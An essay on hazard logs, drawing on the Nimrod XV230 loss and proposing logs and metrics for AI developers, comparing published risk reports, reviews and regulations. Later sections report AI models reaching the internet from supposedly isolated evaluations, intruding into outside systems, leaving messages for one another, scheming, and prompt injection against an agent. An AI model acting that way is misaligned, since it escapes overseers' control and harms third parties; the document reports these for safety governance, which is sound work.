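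Nobody on the receiving side checked the work properly. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and signed off without reading any of the reports.

The project team still had to rate the outstanding risks, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, later said the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

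The share of open entries was therefore most informative when it was highest. Anyone who asked for it at the handover would have learned that the work was far from finished. The log looked much better once the project team had rated the remaining risks, but the hot duct was still close to the fuel.

### How closure becomes a target

The review describes rushed work and cut corners at BAE Systems, and a ministry under heavy financial pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation aimed to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one chapter of the review, also lists a staff reduction programme that began in 2002 and aimed for cuts of 20% to 40%. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets.

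Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes that sees an open entry as unfinished paperwork, and the quickest way to finish it is to change the entry without changing the aircraft.

An invented example shows how a target can have this effect even if everyone starts out honest. A team has 100 entries, of which 40 are open, and its manager wants all of them closed before a release. The team properly closes 35 that need only a test or a missing document. The other five need months of engineering and account for 90% of the risk from the original 40. The team can now report that 95% of its entries are closed, although it has dealt with only a tenth of that risk.

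If entries are still open a week before release, the team can delay the release or review its estimates. Where a catastrophic accident is tolerable if it is "improbable" but not if it is "remote", changing the rating from "remote" to "improbable" is enough to close an entry. The change may be justified, since early estimates are often cautious. But a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the team changed the rating because it had a better estimate or because it wanted to avoid a delay.

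An AI team would find it especially easy to justify closing entries, because it can nearly always say that its testers have not seen the model do what the entry describes. The team can also keep the count of open entries low by no longer looking for new hazards. A red-teaming exercise in the last week before a release will probably add open entries, so a manager who rewards a low count gives people a reason to postpone the exercise.

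### What the later rules fix

The current defence procedure, SMP11, would have made it harder for the Nimrod handover to go unchallenged. The Ministry of Defence requires completed actions and a written justification before closure. It also wants reports from the log to distinguish controls already in place from those only being considered or planned, so such a report could not list a recommendation for "further work" as an existing control. The project's safety committee regularly reviews outstanding issues, and auditors, assessors and regulators can inspect the log.

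These rules expose a bad closure only if someone checks. The Nimrod project team and QinetiQ could have read BAE Systems' reports but did not. Requiring a justification also does not guarantee a good one. The project team could have completed the entry by writing "improbable, because the fleet has flown for 30 years" in the appropriate field.

Better software will not solve this either. The ministry's procurement organisation still requires Cassandra, or its online version, by default, and a team that wants to use another tool must show that it offers the same level of detail. Cassandra can show that H73 has a rating and who entered it, but not whether the rating is sensible.

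Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, criticised safety cases for their length, obscure language and "audits of process only". He wanted people to ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" An AI team could have an outsider pick ten closed entries each quarter, favouring hazards that could cause the worst accidents, and ask to see the evidence for each. The number of those entries the outsider would have refused to close is more useful than the percentage of all entries closed.

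An independent check of closed entries cannot find a hazard that nobody has entered. Similarly, *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, says that anyone who claims flying orders mitigate the hazards is assuming that people have identified all the credible ones, and has to justify that assumption elsewhere. People may be tempted to justify it by pointing out that new entries have become rare.

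### A log that kept growing

A falling rate of new entries would be some evidence that people had found most of the hazards, if they were still looking just as hard. The European train control log doesn't show such a fall. Its modification history goes back to 2007, and the highest entry number gives a rough measure of its growth:

| Period | Highest entry number, start to end | New numbers a year |
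|---|---|---|
| December 2008 to October 2012 | 29 to 45 | 4.2 |
| October 2012 to December 2015 | 45 to 77 | 10.1 |
| December 2015 to February 2019 | 77 to 105 | 8.7 |
| February 2019 to April 2022 | 105 to 132 | 8.6 |

The rate roughly doubled after 2012 and then stayed fairly steady for almost a decade. Several other things affect these figures, so the doubling does not show that the system became twice as dangerous.

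The number of railways using the system is probably the most important influence on the number of entries. Because UNISIG relies mainly on reports from projects, more projects should mean more entries, even if each project finds fewer problems than before. Projects may also have become more willing to report problems. The log does not record how many projects were contributing each year, so readers cannot use it to calculate the number of entries per project.

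New versions of the specification can introduce hazards, but they seem to explain only part of the growth. The 2022 log fully describes 41 entries between H0046 and H0105, and 38 of these are relevant to baseline 2 trackside equipment, the oldest kind the log covers. Some of the 38 arise only when a newer train runs on the older track. Others are hazards of the older equipment that took years to reach the log.

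Entries also arrive in batches when people search for hazards. UNISIG added nine, H0085 to H0093, in October 2017 as part of a single review. A chart of monthly entries would show a peak that reflects when people did the review, not when the hazards appeared.

Some numbers in the log have no hazard attached, because UNISIG sometimes reserves a number before writing the entry and has emptied other entries. In February 2019 it created eight numbers, H0098 to H0105, on one day. Four had descriptions within three days. Of the other four, three are empty in the 2022 log and one is still under analysis. Of the first 105 numbers, 30 are empty and two are under analysis. If we count only entries with a full description in 2022, the rate of new entries still rises, from 3.7 a year between December 2008 and October 2012 to 6.4 a year between October 2012 and February 2019.

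A project could also discover a new way for an accident to happen without changing the total number of entries. UNISIG added examples to H0019 in 2009 and 2011 without creating a new entry, and in 2012 it removed an example because H0045 now covered it.

An AI team can avoid some of these problems by recording how much testing it has done. Suppose it finds 20 new types of problem in 1,000 red-teaming sessions in spring, and 6 in 200 sessions in summer. The total has fallen by more than two thirds because the team ran fewer sessions, but the number found per 100 sessions has risen from 2 to 3.

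### Estimating the chance of something new

The team can also use repeated reports to estimate how much it has yet to see. If almost every report describes a familiar problem, a new type is probably rare. If many types have come up only once, there are probably others that have not come up at all.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number. It takes its name from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, mathematicians who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. Suppose an AI team has 400 reports of problems with its agent. It sorts them by type and finds 24 types that occur exactly once:

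Chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all reports

= 24 / 400 = 6%

Of the 400 reports, 24 are of a type that appears in none of the other 399. Each of those 24 would have been new to someone who had read all the others, so about 6% of reports are new to a reader who has seen 399. One more report makes little difference, so 6% is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that report 401 will be of a new type.

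The same argument in symbols shows what the estimate leaves out. If type i makes up a fraction pᵢ of all reports, the chance that it is missing from n reports is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next report is of an unseen type is therefore:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when n is large. Neither sum includes severity, so a type that would destroy a company's records but accounts for one report in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the 6%.

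The estimate is also imprecise. If ten types have occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives a standard error of √(24 × 0.94 + 2 × 10) / 400, or about 1.6 percentage points, and so a 95% range of roughly 3% to 9%.

The holding list is a more suitable source of data than the hazard log, provided that the team keeps repeated reports and marks them "duplicate" instead of throwing them away. The log has only one entry for each hazard, so every type would appear to have occurred once and the formula would always give 100%. Fixing known problems also affects the result, because reports of them stop arriving and a larger share of the remaining reports will be new.

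### When the estimate breaks down

Good–Turing assumes that reports are independent. Suppose a popular post describes one way to trick the agent, and 80 people report the same problem. The estimate falls from 6% (24/400) to 5% (24/480), although the team has learned almost nothing about what else might go wrong. The team should count such a cluster as one report, or at least calculate the estimate both ways.

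The result also depends on how the team defines a type. If it counts each of the 24 rare problems as a separate type, the estimate is 6%. If it decides that 20 of them are examples of common types, only four types have occurred once and the estimate falls to 1%. Both classifications might be reasonable, but the team has to choose one before calculating the estimate and stick to it.

The estimate assumes that the next report comes from the same mix of problems as the earlier ones. This is the most serious difficulty for AI, because a model update can change that mix overnight. Suppose the first 50 reports after an update include 12 new types, each seen once, while the other 38 concern types that had already occurred several times. The pooled estimate rises only to (24 + 12) / 450, or 8%, even though 24% of the latest reports were of new types. The 400 older reports keep the estimate low, although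 they describe a version that is no longer in service.

A new use, such as payroll, has the same effect. So does a new scaffold used by outside testers, even if the company's own system stays the same.

The team should start a new count for each major version and use, and compare it with the old one. The team will then have few reports just after a change, when it most needs an estimate. With only 20 reports, the estimate would be too rough to support a decision, so the team should assume there are more hazards to find.

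Software testers face a similar problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. In 2018, Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, proposed that testers treat fuzzing like the search for new species and use estimates such as Good–Turing to decide whether to continue. In 2021, Böhme and colleagues found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer uses its earlier results to choose new inputs, because such a fuzzer gets better at finding faults as it runs.

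Human red-teamers also learn from earlier results, so 6% may well be too low for a team that is improving. The estimate is more trustworthy for reports from ordinary use of an unchanged service. Even there, the team should use it only to argue for more searching, for example when it is 20%, because an estimate as low as 1% is still a weak reason to stop.

### Measures worth reporting

Managers still need a way to tell whether a log is in good order without reading every entry. Four measures are more informative than the totals, mainly because each one points to particular entries that someone can read.

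| Measure | How to calculate it | What should worry a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Age of open entries | Days since the team first opened each entry, listed by severity | Serious hazards that stay open while the team closes easy ones |
| Share closed as not credible | Entries with at least one cause closed on this ground, divided by all closed entries | A high share, or a jump just before a release |
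| Reopening rate | Entries reopened during a period, divided by those closed at the start | A rate near zero despite several updates, or repeated reopening for the same reason |
| Time from discovery to entry | Days from the first evidence of a problem to a new entry or a recorded decision not to open one | A few findings that wait for months |

The average age of open entries can be misleading. If ten entries have been open for 300 days and the team adds ten new ones, the average falls to 150 days even though nobody has fixed anything. A list of the five oldest serious entries is harder to misread and takes up little more space. On the Nimrod, such a list might have brought H73 to the attention of someone senior.

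The share of closed entries marked "not credible" shows how much of the log depends on testers' failure to make the model do something. If 30 of a team's 80 closed entries rely on this ground, a better scaffold could put all 30 in doubt at once, so the team knows roughly how much work to expect. A team can reduce the share honestly by adding controls and testing them, or dishonestly by relabelling the same entries as "accepted". The outsider who examines closed entries each quarter should check for this relabelling.

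The reopening rate is the easiest of the four to misinterpret, because a high figure may mean that people closed entries too early or that they are paying attention. If most entries are reopened because of new weights or a newly found ability, the team is doing its job, but if the reason is that a control never worked, the original closures were poor. If a manager treats every reopening as a failure, people will soon stop reopening entries. A hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", and it was the kind of event that should make a team reconsider a rating.

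Delays between discovery and entry are probably the best early sign of an overloaded team. The train control log gives one example of how much they can vary. UNISIG created the numbers H0116 to H0119 on 27 July 2020, then added two of the hazards after five weeks, another after two months and the last after 13 months. An entry may instead be slow because it is difficult, as the parties have to agree on what to tell every railway. An AI team can avoid most of the wait by opening the entry straight away and marking the analysis as unfinished.

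The team should take the discovery date from the test record or the outsider's first message. If it uses the date somebody added the finding to the holding list, people can make the figure look better by leaving reports in their inboxes.

None of these measures should become a target. A 30-day limit on open entries, for instance, would encourage people to close entries just to meet the deadline. It is better to treat an unusual figure as a reason to read the log entries behind it, which the Nimrod project team and QinetiQ did not do.

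### H-017 in the monthly report

On 30 November 2026, the administrator prepares a report for the operations director. The administrator lists H-017 as 203 days old and reopened twice, once after a scaffold change and once after a model update, although it has been open for only 14 days since the latest reopening. The administrator also notes that the team closed cause (d) as "not considered credible" and later saw the agent do it, so the director asks to see every other entry closed for that reason.

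## What AI developers record today, compared with a hazard log

In the invented example, the operations director can ask for every entry closed as "not considered credible" because the administrator can sort the log by that field. Someone with the same question about a leading AI developer would have to search several long documents. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about the risks of their models, but neither has published a hazard log. Either may keep one internally, or record the same information in incident trackers and review papers that outsiders never see.

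### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, limits and safety test results. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined the cards that developers were publishing in 2025. Most were PDFs or web pages that software could not easily process, and each company organised its cards differently. Few cards recorded failures in use, and the cards did not list the safety incidents that the developer had fixed in the current release. Most also focused on the model and left out the system around it, such as access controls and connections to data.

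Anthropic's risk reports cover several models over a period of months, and the latest, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, is close to a safety case in form. It has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

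OpenAI is still working towards safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called an "aspirational north star" in September. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced models continues reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a review of its safety and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. Both posts describe a process, and OpenAI may keep the safety case for any particular model private.

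| Feature of a hazard log | System cards | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | OpenAI's November 2026 process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent reference number | No shared scheme for hazards | Numbered claims and sections within one report | No public numbering of hazards |
| Status | Test results at release | A rating for each type of threat, such as "low" | Whether the model has passed the review for its next stage |
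| Owner | The developer as a whole | The developer as a whole | An internal safety group can check decisions, and a board committee oversees them |
| Link to version | The model, often without the system around it | Named models and coverage dates, though one model appears only as "Model 2" | The model and its safeguards at each stage |
| Journal of changes | Rare in 2025 | Changes to the company's safety policy since the last report | Published accounts of some incidents |
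| Reopening rule | A new card for a new model | A new report, or an update for one model | A review at the next stage, and an investigation whenever a safeguard fails |

OpenAI's rule on investigations is a good one for a hazard log too, because it applies whether or not the failure did any harm.

### Following a hazard from one report to the next

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) included evidence on "secret keeping". In August, Anthropic made covert capabilities the subject of its first numbered claim. The two topics probably overlap, but readers have to work out which of the April findings bear on the August claim. If both documents had cited the same numbered entry in a hazard log, readers could have looked up the connection.

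The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) compares the ratings in Anthropic's two risk reports. The rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also retroactively changed its rating for existing chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a model that screens for dangerous content.

In a hazard log, the gap would count as a failed control, and the administrator would reopen every entry that relied on the classifier. The log alone would not have revealed the gap, but a reviewer might have asked for a test sooner if the entry had shown when someone last validated the control, as H-017 does for its approval step.

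Anthropic also updated two of its thresholds before the August report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing two reports has to check whether the thresholds have changed as well as the model. A log entry can avoid this confusion by recording the criterion that applied when it was closed.

Anthropic discloses mistakes as well as ratings. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several of these mistakes by section number, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. A hazard log would link that case to every claim that depends on monitoring, such as Anthropic's claim that it would probably mitigate certain kinds of harm from internal use. Anthropic may have traced those claims internally, but readers of Anthropic's public report would have to trace them themselves.

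### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August claims about misalignment. They call their review relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

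METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

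In hazard log terms, METR accepted the status of the entry but not all the grounds for it. The ground it found most convincing, that the models cannot do enough damage, is also the most likely to fail when a better model or scaffold arrives. A log that recorded each ground separately would have made this weakness obvious, and Anthropic would have known to reopen the entry as capabilities improved. But it would not have improved Anthropic's tests, and if those tests cannot detect a higher risk, the log will continue to record the risk as low.

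METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

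The reviews also show that it can be hard to tell which version of a document is current. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a revised version on 3 March. When METR published its first review on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. METR explained the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. A hazard log's journal would explain each change to the report in the same way, giving its date and reason.

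### Test environments that were not offline

Anthropic and OpenAI both had incidents in 2026 because a test environment was less isolated than they had assumed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner built all four evaluations.

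Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

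A traceable log could have narrowed the search by recording "this environment has no internet access" as a numbered assumption, linked to every evaluation that relied on it. Anthropic could then have started with the evaluations from that partner. The links would have to be complete, though, and the first scan missed some transcripts because Anthropic did not know those runs had internet access.

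In July, models in a security evaluation at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, they reached the internet through an internal service for software packages, which they also used to leave messages for one another. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet a different way, by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

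The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

A hazard log would treat these as two causes of one hazard, a model in an isolated environment reaching the internet. The September incident would have opened that entry for the second time in three months, which is a reason to check every other service that crosses the boundary. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If detection still takes up to 15 minutes, it accounts for most of the remaining delay, and the entry would show that it is now the control that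 matters most.

Each company could have warned the other by publishing even a one-line entry about the false assumption, but neither could have learned about the other's incidents from a private log.

### Duties to update in the EU and California

The nearest public equivalent of a reopening rule is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer writes a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

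The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, extra computation and new uses after release, as well as advances in evaluation methods. A serious incident or near miss can also be a trigger, even if it involved a similar model from another developer.

If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the model's report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish the update within a "reasonable" time. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed. The AI Office should receive each update within five business days of its completion.

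"Reasonable" is vague, and the Code has no status for a report that is in doubt but not yet revised. In a hazard log, the administrator can show that an entry is in doubt by reopening it on the day a finding arrives, before the analysis is done.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has fewer duties of this kind:

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report on a model | Update whenever something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Publish when releasing a new or substantially modified model |
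| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who can read the safety report | The AI Office sees it in full, and the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions that the developer must describe and justify |

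Under the Code, the developer also sends a progress report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A hazard log could supply most of the contents of these reports. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law does not require a developer to revise its report when an unchanged model proves more capable.

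OpenAI combined its EU and Californian duties in one framework in May 2026. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and makes one of its companies responsible for complying in the EU and another in California. A hazard log would be more specific, naming the team responsible for each control.

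Both sets of rules focus on very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm from an agent deleting one company's orders falls far below those thresholds, so a developer could meet all these duties without recording the hazard in H-017.

### A hazard log inside a system card

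Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat want developers to add a hazard log to the system card. Their "Hazard-Aware System Card" describes the system's architecture, lists its known hazards and the safeguards against each, and records the problems fixed in each version. Each hazard has an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142, made up of an abbreviation for "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number.

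Their example is an invented health chatbot whose users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard a number, and engineers adjust the safeguard model and the system prompt. The team then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with a changelog that links the hazard to both changes and to an internal incident report.

The card has several of the features missing from the documents above, including reference numbers, a journal and links to versions. Software can generate much of the card while building the system, and can use it to block a release if a hazard has no mitigation status.

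Other parts of the proposal are weaker. The team in the example recognises the problem as a variant of a known hazard but gives it a new number. A hazard log would list it as another cause under the existing entry, so that anyone reviewing the hazard would see both causes. The example includes the version and the date, but not who accepted the remaining risk or how hard anyone tried to get around the fix. Developers would assign their own numbers until a central body existed, and the proposal acknowledges that these could overlap.

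### Whether developers need a log

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue for bringing hazard logs to AI. They studied the safety cases AI researchers had proposed for the most capable models and found that most dealt with the decision to release, whereas safety engineers expect a safety case to follow a system from early design until it goes out of service.

They compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only part of the argument for its safety. By contrast, they think AI researchers tend to argue that a model is safe because testers found no problem with it.

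Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers are in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs, since they already run evaluations, write about safety concerns and publish system cards. This work provides the raw material for a log, but someone still has to turn each capability finding into a hazard entry, find an owner for each control and decide on a status.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this as an example and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. A log entry would still need to state who accepted that risk, and for which model and uses.

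Others argue that documents written to show that a system is safe discourage people from finding out whether it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system was unsafe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

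Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They blame the problem on "paper safety", in which people complete the safety process only to approve a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues may be too optimistic about how easily a company can avoid this, given what happened to the Nimrod's log under pressure to finish.

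Leveson's objection applies less to a hazard log than to a safety case, because each log entry begins with a way the system could do harm. It still applies when a team closes an entry, because the team has to argue that it has done enough. If a different person looked for reasons to keep each entry open, that would answer much of the objection. On balance, the case for a log is stronger, mainly because a developer that only collects evidence still needs somewhere to record what each new result puts in doubt.

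OpenAI's recent proposals would require documentation during training, which partly addresses the complaint that developers consider safety only at release. They contain less detail about what happens to a model's safety argument in the months after release, when a hazard log would be most useful.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A full public log would help attackers decide what to try. In May, an attacker who read entry H-017 would have learned that the company had not tested its approval step on commands inside scripts, and that hidden instructions in a file might hijack the agent.

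Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing the design, the evaluation methods and a general description of each hazard, while sharing details such as red-team prompts and filter thresholds only with trusted people. They point out that critics once expected open-source code to help attackers, but openness led people to find and fix flaws faster. The comparison is less reassuring for AI models because a weakness may last until the developer trains a new model, and even longer in copies whose weights are public, while programmers can often fix a software bug within days.

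Secrecy can also mislead readers. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have known it.

Independent reviewers can reduce this problem. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little benefit to the public. METR and an internal review team could read the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For its November 2026 review, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on what was redacted.

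OpenAI has started letting outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this sort of access could check a sample of withheld log entries against the reasons for withholding them.

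A developer could reasonably treat accidents and attacks differently. An entry about an agent misunderstanding an instruction gives attackers little help, and deployers need to read it, just as NHS organisations need their suppliers' hazard logs, so the developer could publish most of it straight away. If an entry is about deliberate misuse, attackers can learn even from the word "open" that the hazard may lack a working control. The developer might therefore withhold everything except the number, the date and the reason for secrecy until it had a fix. Readers would still know that the entry existed.

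### H-017 and the developer's public index

On 3 December 2026, the developer publishes an index of its hazard log. It lists D-88 as open for version 4.2 and notes that some customers have accepted condition AC-12, but withholds which kinds of script can get past an approval step. The company already has those details from its own tests, so the administrator links H-017 to the public entry and keeps the test results private.
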